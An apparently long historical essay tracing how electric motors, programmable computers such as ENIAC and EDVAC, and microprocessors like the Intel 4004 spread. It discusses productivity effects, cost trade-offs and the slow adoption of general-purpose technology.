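Devine's figures for American factories, in thousands of horsepower, show how quickly motors took over the driving of machinery:

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines driving machines directly | All sources | Electric share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 16 | 4,581 | 5,848 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 475 | 8,022 | 9,853 | 5% |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 12,026 | 18,563 | 25% |
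| 1919 | 15,612 | 11,491 | 29,394 | 53% |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 6,857 | 43,158 | 78% |

The electric share rose by 20 to 28 percentage points in each decade after 1899, so no decade stands out as a jump. It passed 10 per cent in about 1903 and reached 86 per cent by 1939. Motor capacity grew fastest at the beginning, doubling about every three years between 1899 and 1909, compared with about every nine years in the 1920s.

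These figures don't show how many factories used each layout, because nobody collected comprehensive data on that. Devine infers from engineering debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. The ratio of power capacity to capital in manufacturing supports this. It barely changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by more than a third by 1929, as expected if factories were replacing shared motors with individual ones.

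### David's explanation of the delay

The economic historian Paul David made this slow change famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). Economists at the time were puzzled that computers were spreading through American business without clearly improving productivity. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, which generate electric current. Two decades after the first power stations, electric lighting had reached only 3 per cent of American homes, and motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving factory machinery.

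David's main explanation is that the old factories still worked. An owner with a sound building and a usable steam engine would have lost money by scrapping them to get a better layout. Unit-drive factories therefore appeared first in growing industries that needed new buildings anyway, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment. Elsewhere, manufacturers added motors to the shafting they already had. They ended up with more equipment but missed many of the gains from redesign, which held down measured productivity.

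The horsepower figures fit this explanation well. Between 1909 and 1919 motors accounted for all the net growth in factory power, yet the capacity of steam engines driving machines directly fell by only 4 per cent. Manufacturers had largely stopped choosing steam for new capacity, but they kept their existing engines. Steam capacity then fell by 40 per cent in the 1920s, when investment in new plant was high.

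Japan provides further support, because its factories had less time to build up a stock of steam engines. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that Japan's age of steam was much shorter than America's or Britain's. From the mid-1920s the electric share of power in Japanese factories closely followed the American figures.

Inexperience, as well as old equipment, slowed electrification. Architects and engineers had to learn how to design electric factories, and David argues that they learned slowly because they relied on new construction to gain experience. Machine tools also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

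Cheap power from utilities also arrived late. David and Wright date the decisive fall in real electricity prices to after 1914–1917, when large regional power stations were replacing factories' own generators. But the lack of cheap utility power can't explain the whole delay. In 1909, manufacturers generated the electricity for 64 per cent of factory motor capacity themselves, so large firms could electrify without a utility. Small firms, which often could not afford a power plant, had more reason to wait.

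David and Wright warn against using this history to predict how fast later technologies will spread, because that depends on private decisions and public policy. The forty-year change from steam to electric drive may not have been slow. Devine calls it perhaps the fastest and most complete energy transition of its period, and steam, by comparison, had its greatest effect on British growth about a century after Watt's invention.

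### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Economists measure the effect of better methods and machines with total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not account for. Its growth rate is:

growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show a sharp change after 1919:

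| Change over the decade | Output | Hours worked | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–1919 | +41% | +25% | +71% |
| 1919–1929 | +64% | −5% | +8% |

Assuming income shares of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour, total factor productivity grew by about 0.2 per cent a year in the first decade and 5.1 per cent a year in the second. David and Wright also estimated that it grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. They found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

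David compared industries to estimate how much of this was due to electricity. Productivity tended to accelerate more in industries that added more electric-motor capacity, and this relationship statistically accounted for about half of the 5-point rise between the two decades. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) cites a similar regression by David and Wright, in which unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

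The two estimates agree, but they are hardly independent, since they share an author and cover the same period. Motor capacity is also only a rough proxy for unit drive. More seriously, industries building new factories could adopt unit drive and make many other improvements at the same time, so some of the gain attributed to motors may have come from assembly lines, better management or newer equipment.

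David and Wright themselves reject a purely technological explanation. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and laws passed in the 1920s kept immigration low. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour more carefully and keep experienced workers. Electric factories made it easier to do so, but wages rose largely for other reasons.

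The British experience supports their caution. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as America's. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before the war. The improvement was clear but much smaller than America's. Electrification probably helped in both countries, while differences in labour markets, education and management affected how much each gained.

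Manufacturing was about 30 per cent of the American economy, so a gain of 2.4 points there adds about 0.7 points to national growth. Crafts estimates that without this gain from reorganised factories, electricity would have contributed only about 0.3 points a year in the 1920s. The total is about 1 percentage point a year, well above the 0.38 points that steam contributed at its peak in Britain. About two-thirds of electricity's contribution depends on the regression, and the estimate would fall considerably if some of the gain attributed to motors had other causes.

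### From a shared home motor to a motor in every appliance

In the home, the electric motor was at first a general-purpose machine and later a part of special-purpose ones. Around 1918 the mail-order company Sears, Roebuck sold a home motor with separate attachments for jobs such as sewing, mixing food and running a fan. Later, sewing machines, mixers and fans each had their own motor built in.

Sharing a motor makes sense only while motors are expensive compared with the trouble of moving them. Suppose a motor costs $9 and a household wants to power three appliances. Sharing one motor saves $18, the price of two more. If someone changes the attachment three times a week and each change takes five minutes, the household spends 13 hours a year on it, or 130 hours in ten years. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the household values its time at less than about 14 cents an hour. If the price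 of a motor falls to $2, sharing saves only $4, and the threshold drops to about 3 cents.

Built-in motors also let a manufacturer match the motor's size and speed to one job, and let the household run the fan and the mixer at the same time. As motors became cheaper, a collection of special-purpose machines therefore replaced a general-purpose machine that had to be switched between jobs. The motor was still a general-purpose component, but each product that contained one did a single job. Programmable chips later spread inside dedicated products in much the same way.

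The alternating-current motor, which Westinghouse began selling in 1892, was cheaper and simpler than earlier types, but its speed was hard to vary. This mattered less as manufacturers bought more machine tools that did one operation at nearly constant speed. General-purpose motors and special-purpose machine tools spread together, though Devine could not tell whether the cheaper motors encouraged this specialisation or benefited from it.

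### Where the sudden changes were

An electric motor was first used in a factory probably in 1883. Within about three years, Sprague was selling motors that could drive many kinds of machine, but the range of tasks motors actually did grew over decades, as manufacturers replaced buildings and machines.

Performance and cost improved more steadily. A motor turned a shaft much as a steam engine did, and the typical coal saving from group drive was modest. The efficiency of electricity generation rose a little more than fourfold between 1905 and 1955, doubling about every 25 years. Electricity prices fell faster after 1914, but because of many power stations and longer transmission lines rather than one invention.

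The most abrupt change was in productivity. According to Crafts, manufacturing productivity grew by 0.5 per cent a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year in the 1920s. At the earlier rate, the gains of the 1920s would have taken about a century. The surge was faster growth across thousands of factories rather than a discontinuity. It came some forty years after the first factory motors, when manufacturers were building factories designed for electric motors.

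## Computers: from single-purpose calculators to stored programs, 1830 to 1955

Until the Second World War, almost all calculating machines on sale could only add, according to *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), an economist's study of 253 devices. By 1955, users could switch an electronic computer between simulating a nuclear explosion, forecasting the weather and working out a payroll by loading a different program. This is the most commonly cited example of a sudden jump to generality.

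The change took several steps, however. The biggest jump in speed came from ENIAC, an American machine that at first took about a day to rewire for each new problem. The stored-program design, which made it easy to switch problems, came later, and the first machines to use it were slower than ENIAC.

### Machines for one kind of calculation

The English mathematician Charles Babbage began work on the Difference Engine in the early 1820s, when navigators and astronomers relied on printed tables calculated by hand. In the usual account, which Swade retells in *Automatic Computation*, Babbage and his friend John Herschel were checking astronomical tables in 1821, and Babbage wanted a machine that would remove the risk of human error.

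Babbage's Difference Engine made tables by repeated addition. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 rise in steps of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each step is 2 larger than the last. A machine that holds the latest square and the latest step can therefore find the next square with two additions: 9 + 2 = 11, then 25 + 11 = 36. The method works for any formula made of powers of x, with an extra column of wheels for each higher power. Such formulas can also closely approximate logarithms and sines over a short range. The engine could thus produce many different tables, but only by repeating one fixed pattern of additions. Babbage never finished a full-size engine, but the Science Museum in London built a working one in 1991 from a later version of his design.

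Tide predictors, which William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) introduced in the 1870s, were also machines for one kind of sum. The height of the tide at a port is roughly the sum of many regular waves, whose rhythms depend on the movements of the Moon and the Sun:

h(t) = h₀ + A₁cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

For each wave, a turning crank moved one pulley up and down. A single cord ran over all the pulleys and added their movements together, and a pen on its free end drew the tide. An operator could set the machine for another port by adjusting the size and starting point of each wave.

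Herman Hollerith's electrical tabulator counted punched cards for the American census of 1890. Each card represented one person, and the holes recorded facts such as age and sex. The tabulator could not subtract, multiply or divide, but Nordhaus reports that it counted people by category far faster than any other method. In a government test in 1889, it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds.

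### Machines that users could rearrange

Later punched-card machines had plugboards, panels on which an operator connected sockets with cables to choose, for example, which columns to add up. Each machine still did one operation, such as sorting or totalling. Scientists used these machines for long calculations from the 1930s onwards. A room of them was fairly general because of its human operators. *Where Code Comes From*, a column in Communications of the ACM by the historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley, points out that the operators did most of what a program does now, carrying the cards from one machine to the next and deciding what to do with them.

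Vannevar Bush's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed the differential analyser in about 1931. It solved equations that describe how a quantity changes from moment to moment. Its main component was a small wheel resting on a spinning disc. The farther the wheel is from the disc's centre, the faster the disc turns it. If the wheel is at distance y from the centre while the disc turns by a small amount dx, the wheel turns in proportion to y × dx, so its total rotation measures the integral ∫ y dx. Shafts and gears linked several of these devices, so the output of one became the input of another in the pattern the equation required.

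Operators changed the equation by rearranging the shafts and gears. U.S. Army Ordnance's *The ENIAC* (1961) says that the analyser at the Army's ballistics laboratory could handle many types of problem but had certain limitations. Any such machine had limited accuracy because it represented numbers by how far its shafts had turned. It also couldn't do jobs that didn't involve continuous change, such as sorting names.

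Colossus, which British codebreakers used from 1944, showed that large electronic machines could work. It used vacuum tubes, which can switch electric current on and off far faster than any moving part. Operators could set switches and plugs to run different tests on an intercepted German message, but it was still a codebreaking machine. Ceruzzi reports in *To the First Generation* that Britain had built ten by 1946 and that nobody mentioned them publicly until 1970. Most people who designed computers after the war therefore knew nothing about them.

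### Babbage's general-purpose design

Babbage had designed a much more general machine a century before. The Analytical Engine, which he began planning in the 1830s, would have kept numbers in a "store" and read its instructions from chains of punched cards. One chain specified the sequence of arithmetic operations, and another specified which numbers in the store to use. Further cards would have wound the chain back to repeat a group of operations. In 1844 Babbage added an instruction to check whether a number was zero and, if so, to skip a given number of cards. The engine's next step could then have depended on its own results, which was not possible with the Difference Engine.

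Nobody built the Analytical Engine, and Babbage never settled on a complete design. According to Communications of the ACM, no designer of calculating machines tried to revive the idea over the next nine decades, and the people who built similar machines in the 1940s did not know Babbage's designs.

There was also little demand for it. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made only about 330 calculating machines of all kinds by 1870. The total reached about 910,000 by 1920, but the buyers were mostly offices that wanted to add columns of figures. Slow machinery probably mattered too. A clerk can easily choose the next step for a machine made of gears, so automating the choice saves little time. It saves much more when a machine does thousands of operations a second.

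### Programs on paper tape

In 1941 the engineer Konrad Zuse completed the Z3 in Berlin. It calculated with relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes, and read its arithmetic instructions from punched tape. It had no instruction for choosing between two courses of action, so by the usual standard it was not universal.

In 1998 the computer scientist Raúl Rojas showed that it was universal in principle. The method is to join the ends of the tape into a loop, calculate both possible results at every choice, and use arithmetic to discard the unwanted one. Suppose a test gives t = 1 if it succeeds and t = 0 if it fails. Then

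result = t × a + (1 − t) × b

equals a in the first case and b in the second, although the machine has followed the same instructions both times.

Haigh (2013), in *'Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful*, calls this "an impressive party trick". The tape would be impossibly long, and a person could do the calculation faster by hand. A machine can therefore pass the yes-or-no test for universality without gaining any practical use. Haigh adds that minor changes would have made the Z3 universal in the ordinary way, but the idea and its benefits were not yet widely understood.

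The Harvard Mark I, which IBM built and Harvard began using in 1944, also took its instructions from paper tape. To repeat a sequence, operators glued the ends of the tape together. When the repetition was complete, the machine stopped, and an operator put in the next tape. This was practical because each pass through a loop took minutes. Later machines had several tape readers and could switch between them automatically. IBM's Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator of 1948 had dozens, and some of its rolls of tape weighed 400 pounds, so engineers built a lift to hoist them.

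### Setting up ENIAC for a new problem

ENIAC began with a request for faster artillery tables. Gunners needed a table for each combination of gun and shell to find the right firing angle. Winegrad and Akera, in *A Short History of the Second American Revolution*, report that one trajectory took up to 40 hours with a desk calculator and about 30 minutes on the University of Pennsylvania's differential analyser. Each table required hundreds of trajectories, so a table could take most of a month even with the analyser. In 1943 the Army agreed to pay for ENIAC, an electronic machine that the physicist John Mauchly and the engineer J. Presper Eckert had proposed at the university. They completed it in late 1945.

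Paper tape was too slow to deliver instructions to ENIAC's circuits, so operators wired each program into the machine. ENIAC consisted of several dozen units. Twenty of them, called accumulators, could each store a ten-digit number and add to it, while others multiplied, looked up values or read punched cards. When a unit finished its work, it sent a pulse down a wire to the next unit. The pulse only started that unit, and the unit's switches determined what it did. To multiply after adding, for example, an operator ran a wire from an accumulator to the multiplier and set the multiplier's switches. A unit called the master programmer counted repetitions and could redirect the pulses when a condition was met.

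Haigh, Priestley and Rope's *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* explains why planning a program was awkward. The multiplier had 24 sets of controls, so a program could contain at most 24 separate multiplication steps. The accumulators had 240 sets between them, and the master programmer had ten counting devices. A program could therefore run out of one kind of control while many others were free. Once the plan was ready, changing the cables and switches took about a day.

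Historians and computer scientists disagree about how general this made ENIAC. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) describe it as universal in theory but tailored to particular calculations in practice. They say the Army used it mainly for artillery tables and had to rewire it for even a slightly different calculation. Haigh and Priestley call ENIAC general-purpose in their column, citing problems as different as weather forecasting and finding prime numbers.

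Both descriptions need some qualifying. The weather forecasts date from 1950, after engineers had changed how ENIAC worked, so they are weak evidence of what the original machine could do. But the work on prime numbers dates from 1946, and ENIAC's first program, according to the encyclopedia article *ENIAC*, tested whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible. The original machine could therefore handle a wide range of problems, even if artillery took up most of its time. Thompson and Spanuth are right that switching it to a new task took a lot of work, though operators could change the input numbers without rewiring it. Whether the 1945 ENIAC was a general-purpose machine depends largely on whether a day spent moving cables counts as rebuilding it.

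The computer scientist Brian Randell raised a different objection in 1981. He argued that ENIAC was not general-purpose because it could not use its results to select which item in its writable memory to work on next. Without this ability, a program cannot easily search a list or work through a table that it has made.

### The 1945 design for EDVAC

ENIAC's designers knew its weaknesses before they finished it. In the spring of 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had joined their discussions, described a successor in the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. Historians still argue over how much of the design came from Eckert and Mauchly.

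In EDVAC, a program was a list of coded instructions in the machine's memory. A program to add two numbers might look like this:

- Fetch the number in location 100.
- Add the number in location 101.
- Put the result in location 102.

The machine would carry out the instructions in order unless one made it jump to another place in the list. Switching to a new problem meant loading a new list instead of moving cables.

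People now call such machines stored-program computers, a phrase that probably began with an IBM team in 1949. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, argue that it combines three separate ideas:

- **The modern code paradigm** is a way of writing programs. A program is a single list of coded instructions in numbered locations. The machine runs it without human help, can jump to another part of the list, and can change which location an instruction refers to.
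- **The von Neumann architecture** is a way of organising the machine. Memory, control and arithmetic are separate units, and the machine does one operation at a time.
- **The EDVAC hardware paradigm** is a choice of components. The machine is fully electronic, works in binary, and has a large, fast memory and as few other parts as possible.

Some designers adopted only some of the ideas. Andrew Booth's ARC computer in Britain used the new code and architecture but was built from relays.

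Few people who built computers in the 1940s described the stored program as Turing's universal machine in physical form, though later writers often do because both can handle instructions as data. Ceruzzi notes that speakers at the post-war computing conferences almost never cited Turing. The *First Draft* even restricted a program to changing only the addresses in its own instructions. Eckert's reasons for keeping programs in memory were practical. Doing so shortened the set-up time and let the user decide how to divide the space between instructions and data.

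### Why memory was the main obstacle

EDVAC's design depended on a large memory that nobody yet knew how to build reliably. ENIAC's fast writable memory held only 200 decimal digits and used about 11,000 of the machine's nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes, or 55 per digit. The *First Draft* called for 8,192 words of 32 binary digits each, roughly 400 times ENIAC's capacity. At that rate, EDVAC's memory would have needed about 4.5 million tubes. This is a slight overestimate, because some of ENIAC's 11,000 tubes also did addition.

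Eckert's solution was the mercury delay line. A device at one end of a column of mercury turns electrical pulses into sound. Sound travels through mercury much more slowly than a signal travels along a wire, so the column can hold many pulses at once. At the far end, a circuit turns them back into electrical pulses and sends them back to the start. A few vacuum tubes can keep a long string of digits circulating this way.

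The new computers were much smaller. Haigh and colleagues put the Cambridge computer EDSAC at about 3,000 tubes, the Manchester Mark 1 at 1,300 and the Pilot ACE, a machine based on Turing's plans, at 800. They attribute most of the reduction to new, cheaper kinds of memory. Using one central adder instead of an adding circuit in every accumulator reduced the number of tubes further.

Delay lines were hard to make reliable. In 1947 the Army decided to add a 1,000-digit delay line to ENIAC, but it proved unusable when it arrived in May 1949. EDVAC was not complete until 1951. At Manchester, engineers stored digits as spots of electric charge on a cathode-ray tube and built a small computer, the Baby, mainly to test this memory. On 21 June 1948 it ran what many histories call the first stored program. Shustek (2016), in *Programming the ENIAC*, says the program had 17 lines and took 52 minutes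 to find the highest factor of 2¹⁸, an answer everybody already knew. Other computer builders were excited because the memory worked.

Even in 1951, two IBM employees argued that their company's card-controlled calculator had an advantage over stored-program machines, whose users had to keep programs short because storage was limited.

### Converting ENIAC in 1948

ENIAC was already running EDVAC-style programs by the time the Baby first worked. In about April 1947, von Neumann had realised that ENIAC's "function tables" could hold a program. These were banks of knobs that each stored one decimal digit, about 4,000 in all. Users had previously set them to values that a calculation needed to look up. ENIAC could not write to the tables, but a program rarely has to change while it runs.

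The mathematician Adele Goldstine produced a detailed plan by July 1947, and a group under Jean Bartik, one of ENIAC's first programmers, developed it further. Under the plan, ENIAC's existing cables and switches would form a fixed control system. The machine would read a two-digit code from the tables, carry out the matching operation and go on to the next code. Users could then change a program by turning knobs, without touching the cables.

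The physicist Nick Metropolis and the programmer Klara von Neumann had 79 instructions working on ENIAC by 6 April 1948 and demonstrated the system six days later. The first real job, a simulation of nuclear chain reactions for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, kept failing until Metropolis slowed ENIAC's clock from 100,000 to 60,000 pulses a second. They finished the job on 10 May. The second version of the simulation program had about 840 instructions, too many for the 512-word memory of EDSAC, which began working a year later.

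The conversion made ENIAC slower, since an addition took six times as long and the machine could no longer do several operations at once. But switching to a new problem probably took an hour instead of a day. If whole jobs also took six times as long to run, the converted machine finished sooner, including setup, on any job that ran for less than about 4.6 hours on the original (6H + 1 < H + 24, where H is the original running time in hours). This estimate ignores that the new programs were also easier to write and correct. By August 1952 the converted ENIAC had worked on about 75 problems, roughly three every two months.

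Haigh and colleagues compare the early machines in detail:

| Machine | First worked | Fast writable memory (bits) | Time for one addition (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, original | Late 1945 | 640 | 200 |
| ENIAC, converted | April 1948 | 640 | 1,200 |
| Manchester Baby | June 1948 | 1,024 | 2,880 |
| EDSAC | May 1949 | 8,704 | 1,500 |
| EDVAC, as planned in 1945 | – | 262,000 | – |

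All the machines that ran the new kind of program were slower at addition than the original ENIAC. ENIAC's users had to fit all their changing data into 200 digits. EDSAC had nearly 14 times as much writable memory, but still only a thirtieth of what von Neumann had asked for. Despite its small memory, ENIAC was the only computer doing useful work with programs in the new style from April 1948 until early 1950.

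### How large the jump in speed was

The original ENIAC did 5,000 additions a second, at least 100 times as many as the fastest relay machines, which did 15 to 50 according to Winegrad and Akera. Its advantage over the differential analyser was smaller. In their 1943 proposal, Eckert and Mauchly promised to compute a trajectory in under five minutes, compared with 30 on the analyser, and the finished machine was faster than they had promised.

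Nordhaus's figures give a rough estimate of how far ahead of the trend ENIAC was. Computing power, measured relative to a person calculating by hand, grew by about 6.2 per cent a year between manual calculation and the machines of the late nineteenth century, then by 2.4 per cent a year up to those of 1900–1939. At these rates, a hundredfold increase takes between 75 and 190 years. By AI Impacts' standard, ENIAC's speed is a discontinuity, and quite possibly a large one. The estimate is rough because the relay machines were themselves new and probably ahead of the old trend. Nordhaus also warns that estimates for early machines can differ by a factor of three.

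Computing costs fell much less sharply than computing power rose in the 1940s. Between 1900–1939 and the 1940s, the power of the median machine in Nordhaus's data rose about 94-fold, from 17.8 to 1,670 times manual speed. The cost of a given amount of computing fell only from about $92 to $26, in 2006 prices, because the new electronic machines were also very expensive. The large fall in cost came afterwards, with cheaper machines. In Nordhaus's regression, the cost barely changes before 1945 and then halves about every 18 months over the next decade.

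Nordhaus calls the change around the Second World War a discontinuity and puts the most likely date at 1944, though his data can't clearly distinguish that year from its neighbours. His cost figures show a change in the rate of progress rather than a discontinuity in the sense used here. His regression joins each period's trend line to the next, so it can detect a bend in the trend but not a sudden step. In the long run, the bend matters more than a single hundredfold jump would, because a cost that halves every 18 months falls a hundredfold every ten years.

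### How quickly computers took over other work

The change in design principle is hard to date, even though universality is a yes-or-no property. Babbage's design had the main elements in 1844, the Z3 counts as universal through an impractical trick, and Thompson and Spanuth accept the original ENIAC as universal in theory. The first machines just before and after the change did much the same work, although the physicist David Deutsch describes it as a jump to universality. ENIAC became much easier to use in April 1948 because its users reorganised parts it already had.

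The range of tasks people used computers for grew slowly. Haigh and Ceruzzi's *A New History of Modern Computing* arranges its chapters by what the computer became: first a scientific tool, then a data-processing device, a real-time control system, an interactive tool and a means of communication. Only the first two uses were well established by 1955. Each new use required more memory, better ways to get information in and out, and people to write the programs. The median machine in Nordhaus's data had about 37,000 bits of fast memory in the 1950s and about a million in the 1960s.

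Older machines survived for decades because they were cheap, familiar and worked well for specific tasks. In 1946, the year the public first saw ENIAC, an abacus champion in Tokyo beat an American soldier with an electric calculator in four contests out of five. Punched-card equipment sorted the cards between ENIAC's runs for Los Alamos. IBM earned more from punched-card machines than from computers until about 1962, and it sold the 407, a card-fed accounting machine, until 1976.

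Analogue machines also stayed in use. The American government predicted tides until 1965 with a mechanical predictor it had begun using in 1910. After the war, engineers developed analogue computers that used electronic circuits instead of shafts and discs. These remained common in aircraft and missile design through the 1960s because they could simulate a moving vehicle in real time, which digital computers were often too slow to do. Their use declined in the 1970s as digital machines became fast and cheap enough to do the same work.

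The effect on the economy took longer still. In 1955 there were too few computers to affect national productivity much. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that information technology accounts for a third of American productivity growth since 1974, a period that began almost three decades after ENIAC first ran.

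## Microprocessors: how programmable chips replaced dedicated electronics, 1965 to 1990

The first stored-program computers were running by 1950, but for another twenty years most electronic products had circuits that did one fixed job. In November 1971 Intel, a young Californian maker of memory chips, announced a programmable processor on a single chip. Over the next two decades, manufacturers put such chips into calculators, ovens, factory controls and office machines. The chips improved steadily, but one product they competed with almost disappeared from the market in three years.

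### Why products kept their fixed circuits

A computer in the 1960s cost far more than the circuit it would have replaced, which made it too expensive to build into a radio or a cash register. According to Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs*, a factory that wanted an industrial computer in the middle of the decade had to budget about half a million dollars, roughly half of it for programming and debugging. Competition from smaller machines soon lowered the price, but most installations still cost about $200,000.

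Thompson and Spanuth note in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that a fixed circuit, built for one task, is fast, uses little power and is manageable to design. Its main drawback is that nobody can add a function after it leaves the factory, but this hardly matters in a radio.

Integrated circuits made fixed electronics cheaper to manufacture, but each new chip needed its own design. Engineers drew the layout by hand at hundreds of times its real size, and one chip could take up to a year, according to Google Arts & Culture. A company that wanted several complicated chips therefore needed a lot of engineering time, which was scarce.

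### Busicom's order

In April 1969 Intel agreed to develop a set of chips for a Japanese company that sold calculators under the name Busicom. The company wanted to use them in a range of machines, from desktop calculators to cash registers. Its engineers proposed seven types of chip, according to *History of 4004*, an account by Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, who designed the 4004.

Other sources give different chip counts. IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame Intel 4004 Microprocessor* says eight, although the chips it lists add up to seven. EEJournal's *Say Happy 50th Birthday to the Microprocessor, Part 2* says a dozen, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan says 13, for calculators of different specifications. The larger figures may include chips for the whole product range. Seven is probably the best figure for the proposal itself, since one of the four designers was Masatoshi Shima,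 who brought the proposal to Intel.

Busicom's original design was already partly programmable. It kept instructions in a read-only memory so that the same chips could serve different machines, and Busicom had been selling products that worked this way, with simpler chips, since 1968. Thompson and Spanuth therefore make the change look bigger than it was when they describe the plan as a chip for one calculator that Intel replaced with a universal processor.

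Marcian Hoff, Intel's liaison with the visitors, was surprised that the calculator's logic was more complicated than that of the general-purpose computers he had used. Each of Busicom's instructions did a lot of work and needed its own circuitry. Hoff proposed a processor with much simpler instructions, which short programs would combine. To add two long numbers, for example, the processor would add one pair of digits, keep the carry, move to the next pair and repeat. This made the circuits simpler but the programs longer.

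Hoff's plan needed only four types of chip:

- The 4001 held the program.
- The 4002 held the data.
- The 4003 provided extra connections to devices such as the printer.
- The 4004 was the processor.

Busicom's engineers objected that they still needed their more powerful instructions. Hoff's colleague Stanley Mazor answered with a 20-byte program that let a single-byte command run a longer sequence of simple steps. Busicom could implement its complicated instructions in software instead of circuitry. Its managers chose Intel's design in October 1969.

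Federico Faggin joined Intel to design the chips in April 1970. The first 4004s arrived that December and did not work at all, because the factory had left out a layer. The next batch worked in January 1971, and Faggin had corrected the remaining faults by March. The processor had about 2,300 transistors on a chip measuring 3 by 4 millimetres. Busicom's finished calculator used ten chips, four of them for the program, and an optional eleventh added square roots.

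### What the 4004 did worse

The 4004 executed about 100,000 instructions a second according to Faggin and colleagues, or 60,000 according to Google Arts & Culture. The figures may differ because some instructions took longer than others. Addition required several instructions for each decimal digit, and the designers expected it to take 80 microseconds per digit. At that rate, adding two ten-digit numbers would take 800 microseconds, four times as long as on the original ENIAC about 25 years earlier.

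Custom circuits can also work at the same time, with one reading the keyboard while another drives the printer. The 4004 had to do such jobs in turn. In Hoff's early version, handling the keyboard took too much program memory, and the processor could not synchronize with outside events. Shima proposed changes that dealt with both problems. Intel never built the seven-chip version, so it is unclear how much speed Busicom gave up, but the loss probably mattered little because a calculator spends most of its time waiting for a key press.

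Intel was slow to see a wider market for the chips. Busicom had paid for their development and held exclusive rights to them. Most people at Intel thought the chips were good mainly for calculators, and partly to prove these colleagues wrong, Faggin used a 4004 to control a machine that tested other 4004s. When Busicom ran into financial trouble and asked for a lower price, Intel agreed in return for the right to sell the chips to others, except for use in desktop calculators. Even then, Hoff and Mazor worried that customers used to minicomputers would find the performance poor.

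A similar chip would probably have appeared soon without Busicom. In December 1969 a Texas company, Computer Terminals Corporation, asked Intel about a memory chip for a new terminal. Hoff and Mazor concluded that they could put the terminal's whole processor on one chip, and Intel launched it as the 8008 in April 1972. Texas Instruments also worked on a processor for the same customer. The technical press announced it five months before the 4004, but the customer reported that it never fully worked.

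### How a gradual fall in price can cause a sudden switch

A shared chip saves money only if enough products use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a custom circuit costs $100,000 to design. A programmable chip costs $400,000 to design, and each product that uses it needs $20,000 of software. For n products, the two approaches cost:

custom circuits: 100,000 × n

shared chip: 400,000 + 20,000 × n

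Both cost $500,000 at five products. From the sixth product onwards the shared chip is cheaper, and each further product saves another $80,000.

This assumes the two kinds of chip cost the same to make. A programmable chip probably costs more, because it contains circuits that a particular product doesn't need and requires memory for the program. If it costs $3 more and each product sells 10,000 units, the shared approach costs an extra $30,000 per product, and the break-even point rises from five products to eight.

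Most manufacturers did not design a programmable chip but bought one, so what mattered to them was its price. Suppose a company expects to sell 10,000 units and could make a custom chip for $5 each. With the design cost, the custom approach comes to $150,000. The programmable chip costs $30 at first, and its price falls by 20 per cent a year:

| Year | Price of programmable chip | Total with programmable chip | Total with custom chip |
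|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.00 | $320,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 | $24.00 | $260,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 | $19.20 | $212,000 | $150,000 |
| 3 | $15.36 | $173,600 | $150,000 |
| 4 | $12.29 | $142,900 | $150,000 |

The price of a programmable chip falls by the same percentage every year, but the chip becomes the cheaper choice only when its price drops below $13. If every company expects to sell about 10,000 units, they all switch in year 4, and programmable chips go from none of the market for new designs to all of it.

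The switch is much slower if companies differ in how many units they sell. The break-even price is 5 + 80,000/V dollars, where V is the number of units. It is $85 for a product that sells 1,000 units and $5.80 for one that sells 100,000. The maker of the first product would choose the programmable chip from the start, while the maker of the second would wait until year 8. A steady fall in price therefore produces a sudden switch only when most buyers have similar break-even prices.

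Growing sales can also make the price fall faster. Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which early customers pay for improvements, which attract more customers, who pay for the next improvements.

### From relay panels to programmable controllers

Factories in the 1960s controlled many of their machines with panels of relays, the electromagnetic switches that some early computers had used for arithmetic. If a drill had to start only when a part was in place and a guard was closed, an electrician connected two relay contacts in a row, so that current reached the drill only if both contacts were closed. To let either of two buttons start the drill, the electrician connected their contacts side by side.

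The rules were thus built into the wiring. To add a condition, such as sufficient oil pressure, an electrician had to stop the machine, fit another relay, rewire the circuit and retest it. GlobalSpec's *How the PLC Revolutionized Industrial Process Control* notes that a large production line might need a room full of racks holding hundreds or thousands of relays, and that changing the rules typically meant ripping out wires and starting again.

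A programmable controller keeps the rules in its memory. It reads the sensors and buttons, works through the rules one at a time, switches the motors on or off, and then starts again. Adding the oil-pressure rule means connecting one new sensor and changing a line of the program, without altering the rest of the wiring.

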